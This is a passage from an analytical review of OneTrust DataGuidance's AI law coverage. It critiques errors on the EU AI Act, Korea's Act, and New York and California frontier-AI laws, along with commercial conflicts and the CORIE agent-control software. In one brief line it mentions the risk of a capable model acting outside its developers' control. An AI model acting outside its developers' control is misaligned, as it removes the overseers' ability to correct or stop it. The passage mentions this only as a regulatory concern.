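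Korea has also amended its Act. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), which translates the country's statutes, dates the amended version to 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, so CSET's translation shows the earlier text. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note on the accompanying draft decree, some changes applied at once and the rest were due on 21 July. The changes include support for people who struggle to use AI services and a scheme to identify AI products that public bodies should consider first when buying.

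### The July 2024 guide

OneTrust's 2024 guide to the EU AI Act is 51 pages long, about ten times the space that the AI Report gives the Act. OneTrust credits four outside contributors: lawyers from Linklaters and two other firms, and the chief operating officer of AI & Partners, a consultancy. The title page and the list of contributors don't mention DataGuidance or its analysts, so it is safer to treat the guide as a OneTrust publication than as DataGuidance research, even though it shares text with the AI Report.

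The guide sorts AI systems into four classes of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The AI Report has three because it merges the last two. Either number is acceptable because the Act doesn't set out four formal classes. It bans some practices, regulates high-risk systems and adds transparency duties for certain others. The inconsistent labels are more of a problem. The guide uses "minimal-risk" for systems with no new duties, while the AI Report uses it for systems with transparency duties and calls those with none "low-risk". A company that used the guide to label its chatbot "limited-risk" would not find that class in the later report, and one that labelled its spam filter "minimal-risk" would appear to have new obligations.

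The guide's section on limited-risk systems is misleading because it opens with the exemptions from high-risk status, which are unrelated to the transparency duties that follow. Annex III systems can avoid high-risk status if they pose no significant risk and do only something minor, such as performing a narrow procedural task or polishing work that a person has already finished. OneTrust explains these exemptions correctly in its section on high-risk AI. A program that sorts job applications by date may qualify for one, but it has nothing to disclose because it doesn't interact with people or generate content. A chatbot has to identify itself as AI, unless that is obvious, even if it was never a candidate for high-risk status. A reader who starts at the limited-risk section would also miss the rule that profiling cancels the exemption, which appears only in the high-risk section.

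Two other errors could do more harm. The guide states that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by EU product law. That is true only of the products in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft and cars. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B to limit how the Act applies to it, which would have been pointless if the limit had already covered both sections. A maker of medical devices, which are in Section A, could wrongly conclude from the guide that it was almost exempt.

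The second error comes from an outside lawyer, who told OneTrust that a third party must assess AI used in employment, education and law enforcement. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, as the European Union confirms in the preamble to the Omnibus. Providers of the others check their own systems. A supplier of recruitment software that believed the guide might have budgeted for an unnecessary outside audit. Outside experts improve other parts of the guide. Peter Church of Linklaters calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep" because its heaviest duties fall on a small number of systems, and he advises companies to begin with an inventory of their software.

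Despite these errors, the guide is easier to check than the AI Report because it gives an article number for most of its statements. The AI Report's EU entry cites only the article on AI literacy, and its Korea entry cites no articles.

### What the summaries are reliable for

The two entries in the AI Report are useful as a first briefing. In ten minutes, a reader can learn that both laws can bind a company with no office in the EU or Korea, that the EU's fines are much larger than Korea's, and that Korea may require a local representative. The entries are not reliable enough for deciding when a project must be finished, whether a particular use is banned or whether a duty is strict, because OneTrust got the answer wrong or omitted it at least once for each of these questions.

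Regular updates would fix only some of these problems. The Omnibus dates and the Korean thresholds came after the report, and a well-kept tracker would have them by now. But the 2027 date, the test for GPAI models and the stricter version of Article 35 were already wrong when the report was published, months after the final texts of both laws became public. An analyst who logs new developments has no particular reason to recheck old sentences, and the date error had already carried over from one publication to the next. Non-subscribers can find the EU's deadlines, including the amendments, in Kateifides's 2026 guide, but Article 113 itself is the safer source for setting a budget or a launch date.

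## How selling compliance shapes the coverage

DataGuidance's subscribers pay for help keeping their employers within the law, and its owner, OneTrust, sells software for the same purpose. This could slant the coverage in three ways. DataGuidance could choose topics by what its clients have to do, favour industry's view of how strict regulation should be, or use legal news to promote OneTrust's software. In the public material, the choice of topics clearly reflects what clients have to do, but there is little sign of a slant towards industry. OneTrust uses the research for promotion, mostly in related events and announcements rather than in the legal summaries.

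### Which risks get attention

The core risks OneTrust prioritised in the AI Report, such as algorithmic discrimination and automated decisions, are ones an ordinary bank, shop or employer can face when using AI. The list leaves out the most severe risks from the most capable models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting outside its developers' control. Lawmakers have begun to regulate those risks through separate rules for a few large developers, and the AI Report covers these rules unevenly.

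The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. OneTrust gives these duties one bullet point, with risk assessments and cybersecurity as examples, and doesn't explain what a systemic risk is. Article 55 of the Act also requires developers to report serious incidents and to test these models adversarially, which means trying to make them misbehave.

OneTrust gives about a page to New York's RAISE Act, which was still an unsigned bill at the time. It explains that the bill would apply to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models. They would have to send a written safety protocol to the state's attorney general before deploying a model, review the protocol every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also prohibit models that create an unreasonable risk of "critical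 harm". OneTrust doesn't define this term, which in the bill meant roughly the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Without the definition, a reader can't tell that the bill is about disasters rather than, for example, biased hiring.

California's SB 53, a similar law, is missing altogether. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, it targets risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. Timing partly explains the omission. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, according to the California Governor's Office, and OneTrust had written at least some of the AI Report by then, since the text treats 1 September as a future date. But SB 53 was already before the legislature that summer, and OneTrust included three other Californian bills, two about automated decisions and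 one about protecting personal information in high-risk AI systems.

That choice makes sense for DataGuidance's clients. Very few companies have spent $100 million on training AI models, and an airline's privacy officer has more use for a page on automated decisions than for one on frontier AI laws. Those laws still matter indirectly to some clients. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so a bank choosing between two AI suppliers could compare their documents. A policy researcher who relied on the AI Report for an overview of AI law would be misled much more than these clients, because it makes AI regulation seem to be mainly about fairness, labels and personal data.

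DataGuidance does cover severe risk. In its entry on Singapore's framework for generative AI, OneTrust notes that current safety techniques don't cover every risk and that humans need to be able to control these systems. OneTrust DataGuidance's *California* (2025), a November round-up of that year's legislation, begins with the governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier and broader safety bill. The article's summary lists transparency, children's safety, healthcare, antitrust and law enforcement as the main themes of the new laws. One of these laws, SB 53, is titled the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, so a compliance publisher can easily file a law about catastrophes under "transparency".

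New York's law has also changed since the AI Report. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text is closer to California's and gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The IAPP calls New York's shift an example of the "Sacramento effect", in which other states copy California. The omitted law, California's SB 53, is therefore the one that other states are most likely to use as a model.

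### Requirements without results

OneTrust explains what a law requires and what the penalties are, but hardly ever whether the law works. New York City, for example, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a bias audit. OneTrust describes the audits, the notices to candidates and the fines of $500 to $1,500. The law had been in effect for more than two years when the AI Report came out, but OneTrust's entry doesn't include the number of employers that had published a summary or the number of fines the city had imposed. OneTrust also notes that Japan's AI law has no penalties, but doesn't discuss whether companies are likely to follow it anyway.

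Clients' needs don't fully explain this gap. A company with a limited budget would want to know which rules regulators enforce and which most of its competitors ignore. DataGuidance's Enforcement Dashboard may give subscribers some of this information, but a count of fines wouldn't show whether bias audits make hiring fairer.

Some of DataGuidance's other material does evaluate laws. After the EU's institutions reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, DataGuidance and the law firm Sidley held a webinar, *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, whose topics included whether the Act had "struck the right balance". Insight articles also offer opinions. For judging whether a law is any good, the signed articles and events are therefore more useful than the summaries, which are best read as descriptions.

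### Whose view of regulation

The clearest opinion on regulation in DataGuidance's public material appears in Eduardo Ustaran's editorial for the March 2025 issue of its magazine. Ustaran, whose legal practice advises multinationals and governments, writes that countries fear their efforts to control AI's risks will hold back economic growth. He thinks deregulation in the United States is having a chilling effect elsewhere and that even the EU seems hesitant. He doesn't want governments to abandon their rules, and he expects the legal frameworks for privacy, cybersecurity and AI to survive.

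He proposes that regulation should pass a "progress-enabling test". He says policymakers who use regulation to restrain progress have a "failed zero-sum attitude", and that framing the issue as safety against innovation is divisive. He cites as good examples a package of measures from Britain's privacy regulator to support economic growth and the European Data Protection Board's work on how AI development can comply with the GDPR. He also wants industry to engage with regulators and teach them about AI, because he thinks nobody can explain the technology better than its developers. In return, he says, companies should be open and truthful about what their technology can do.

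Ustaran takes a moderate version of the industry's position. Its weak point is the role it gives developers, who know their systems best but also gain if a regulator underestimates a risk. He asks for openness and "multiple perspectives", but doesn't mention independent researchers or consumer groups who could check what companies tell regulators. He also dismisses the conflict between safety and innovation too quickly, because a rule that delays a dangerous product restrains progress in the ordinary sense and may still be a good rule.

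The service as a whole doesn't take its position from one editorial. OneTrust DataGuidance's public page of Insight abstracts from late 2024 includes an article by two authors at EIP, an intellectual property firm, on how overregulation could harm Europe's technology companies. On the same page, two authors from the Greek firm Potamitis Vekris consider the threat AI poses to consumers and what the European Commission should focus on in its product liability rules. The AI Report's own entries are mostly neutral. In its entry on a proposed EU directive on algorithmic management at work, OneTrust presents the argument that existing law protects workers too little, without complaining about the cost to employers.

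The authors' backgrounds are less varied than their opinions. Of the 11 articles by outside authors on that page, eight came from law firms alone, two from the companies Cloudflare and Jentis, and one from a law firm and a consultancy together. None came from a university, a regulator, a trade union or a consumer group. Seven of the eight contributors profiled in the magazine's March 2025 issue also work at law firms. The eighth, Sachiko Scheuing, is the European privacy officer of Acxiom, a marketing data company, and wrote the guide to building a privacy and AI compliance programme. Lawyers who advise companies can criticise industry, but they tend to write about a law from the position of the people who have to comply with it, rather than that of, say, a job applicant whom an algorithm has rejected.

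OneTrust also stands to lose money from deregulation, because a company with no AI laws to follow has little need for a legal tracker, compliance software or a technology lawyer. If money distorted the summaries, they would probably exaggerate how much each law demands and how soon. The mistakes in the AI Report go in both directions, so they look like the result of weak checking rather than a sales strategy. The report made Korea's human rights assessment sound stricter than it is, but it also dated the EU's rules on recruitment software a year too late and left out several banned practices.

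### Where research meets sales

OneTrust's newer products bring legal research closer to the software that controls AI systems. In March 2026 OneTrust (2026) announced that its AI governance software would monitor models and agents in real time and enforce rules on them. In September it introduced CORIE, a system for controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software. According to IT Business Net's *OneTrust CORIE™ Governs AI Agents at Machine Speed* (2026), which carries OneTrust's press release, CORIE works in roughly this way:

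1. It takes a company's policies and past decisions on privacy and risk, and combines them with OneTrust's regulatory data.
2. It turns the policies and decisions into rules that apply to every request an agent makes.
3. When the agent tries to use another system, CORIE allows the action, stops it or sends it to a person for review.
4. It records the request, the outcome and the policy behind the decision.

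In OneTrust's example, a marketing agent asks for customer data it isn't permitted to use, and CORIE blocks the request before the AI model sees the data. The announcement doesn't mention DataGuidance, but as OneTrust's regulatory research service, it is the obvious source for at least some of CORIE's regulatory data.

If so, accuracy matters even more. A lawyer who doubts a sentence in a guidance note can look up the statute. Once software has turned the same mistake into a rule, it could wrongly allow or block thousands of actions before anybody notices. The client's own policies provide some protection, since its lawyers should have reviewed them. OneTrust promises to keep its regulatory data current and people in control, but it doesn't explain in the announcement who approves a revised rule when the law changes.

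The Fall release in November 2026 is less about law. IT Business Net describes a library of other companies' AI models, with warnings when a supplier plans to retire one, a map of how a client's AI systems depend on each other, and dashboards that show usage, risks and personal data leaving the system. These features help a company find out what AI it has, which it needs to know before applying any legal summary.

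A DataGuidance webinar on 25 June 2026 shows how the research also works as marketing. Its title, OneTrust's *The EU AI Act May Be Delayed. Your AI Risk Isn’t* (2026), pairs legal news with a warning against complacency. The listed speakers, a OneTrust privacy analyst and three lawyers from Fieldfisher and the Finnish firm Dittmar & Indrenius, were well suited to a legal briefing. The programme covered the changing deadlines and the duties that still deserved priority, as well as "practical steps to operationalize AI governance", which OneTrust sells software to do.

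The title was defensible, because the delay only became law a month later and left the EU AI Act's existing bans and its rules for general-purpose models in force. Discrimination by a hiring tool can also be illegal regardless of the Act's timetable. OneTrust's claim that the pressure on organisations was "only increasing" is harder to defend, because the EU was about to give suppliers of recruitment software another 16 months to comply. The invitation names no OneTrust product, but people had to fill in a form to watch, which presumably gave the company a list of potential customers worried about AI law.

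OneTrust had made a similar pairing the previous autumn, when the list of AI governance events on its website put the October webinar on the AI Report next to one scheduled for eight days later on how to "build your AI Governance tech stack". Some staff also work for both DataGuidance and the rest of OneTrust. Kateifides, who wrote the August 2026 guide to the EU AI Act for OneTrust's blog, was managing editor of DataGuidance's magazine in March 2025.

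None of the AI Report's 40 entries recommends OneTrust's software, and its only advertisement is a paragraph about DataGuidance and the Copilot on the last page. OneTrust has a good commercial reason for this restraint, because clients pay for accurate information about the law and would have reason to cancel if a slanted summary made them miss a deadline. A service with a narrow purpose can also be accurate, just as a road map can leave out geology. The risk of losing clients protects readers best against mistakes that clients are likely to notice. It protects them much less against missing topics or exaggerated urgency, because neither makes any particular statement of law wrong.

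OneTrust also disclaims liability for errors in the AI Report, which it says is for information only, is not legal advice and does not guarantee compliance. Legal publishers commonly use such terms. OneTrust seems to have borrowed part of the disclaimer from a product manual, since it warns that the contents may change because of progress in "methodology, design, and manufacturing". Under these terms, a company that relies on a wrong date in the AI Report will probably have to bear the cost itself.

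### How it compares with other trackers

Several free trackers cover some of the same material. The IAPP publishes one on American states, the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), and the law firms White & Case and Bird & Bird each have an international one.

| Service | Access | Coverage of AI law | Who writes it | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataGuidance | Mostly subscription or trial | Worldwide, alongside privacy law | In-house analysts and outside lawyers | OneTrust's customers |
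| IAPP's state tracker | Free | US state laws and bills that affect private companies | IAPP | Members, training, events and sponsors |
| White & Case's tracker | Free | Selected countries and international bodies | The firm's lawyers | The firm |
| Bird & Bird's tracker | Free | Selected countries | The firm's lawyers | The firm |

DataGuidance's advantage is breadth. A free tracker may be enough for a company that operates in a few large markets, but a company with customers in 60 countries would soon find gaps in it. The IAPP's tracker covers frontier-model laws in the United States better than the AI Report does, since it lists both SB 53 and New York's law as signed. The tracker is also newer than the report, so the comparison is a little unfair to OneTrust, whose own AI Tracker may well include both laws.

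All of these publishers have a stake in the laws they cover. A law firm's tracker advertises the firm, and the IAPP trains and certifies professionals whose jobs depend on compliance laws. Like the AI Report, the IAPP's tracker focuses on duties. It marks which of 12 kinds of obligation each law contains, such as training, labelling or outside review, but has no column for results.

The publishers are also not fully independent of each other. OneTrust has co-sponsored an IAPP series on AI law, and attendees of its customer conference, *TrustWeek* (2026), could earn 12 IAPP continuing education credits. Four of the eight contributors profiled in DataGuidance's March 2025 magazine work at Bird & Bird. If DataGuidance and Bird & Bird agree on a point of Chinese law, the same lawyers may have written both accounts, so an independent second opinion has to come from a firm that didn't contribute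 to the first.

Law firms also republish their DataGuidance articles. Metaverse Law, for example, has the California round-up on its website, with a note that DataGuidance published it first. A firm that reposts an article has usually written it, so the copy isn't an independent endorsement. Non-subscribers can sometimes find the full text of a locked Insight article for free by searching for its title or its author's firm.
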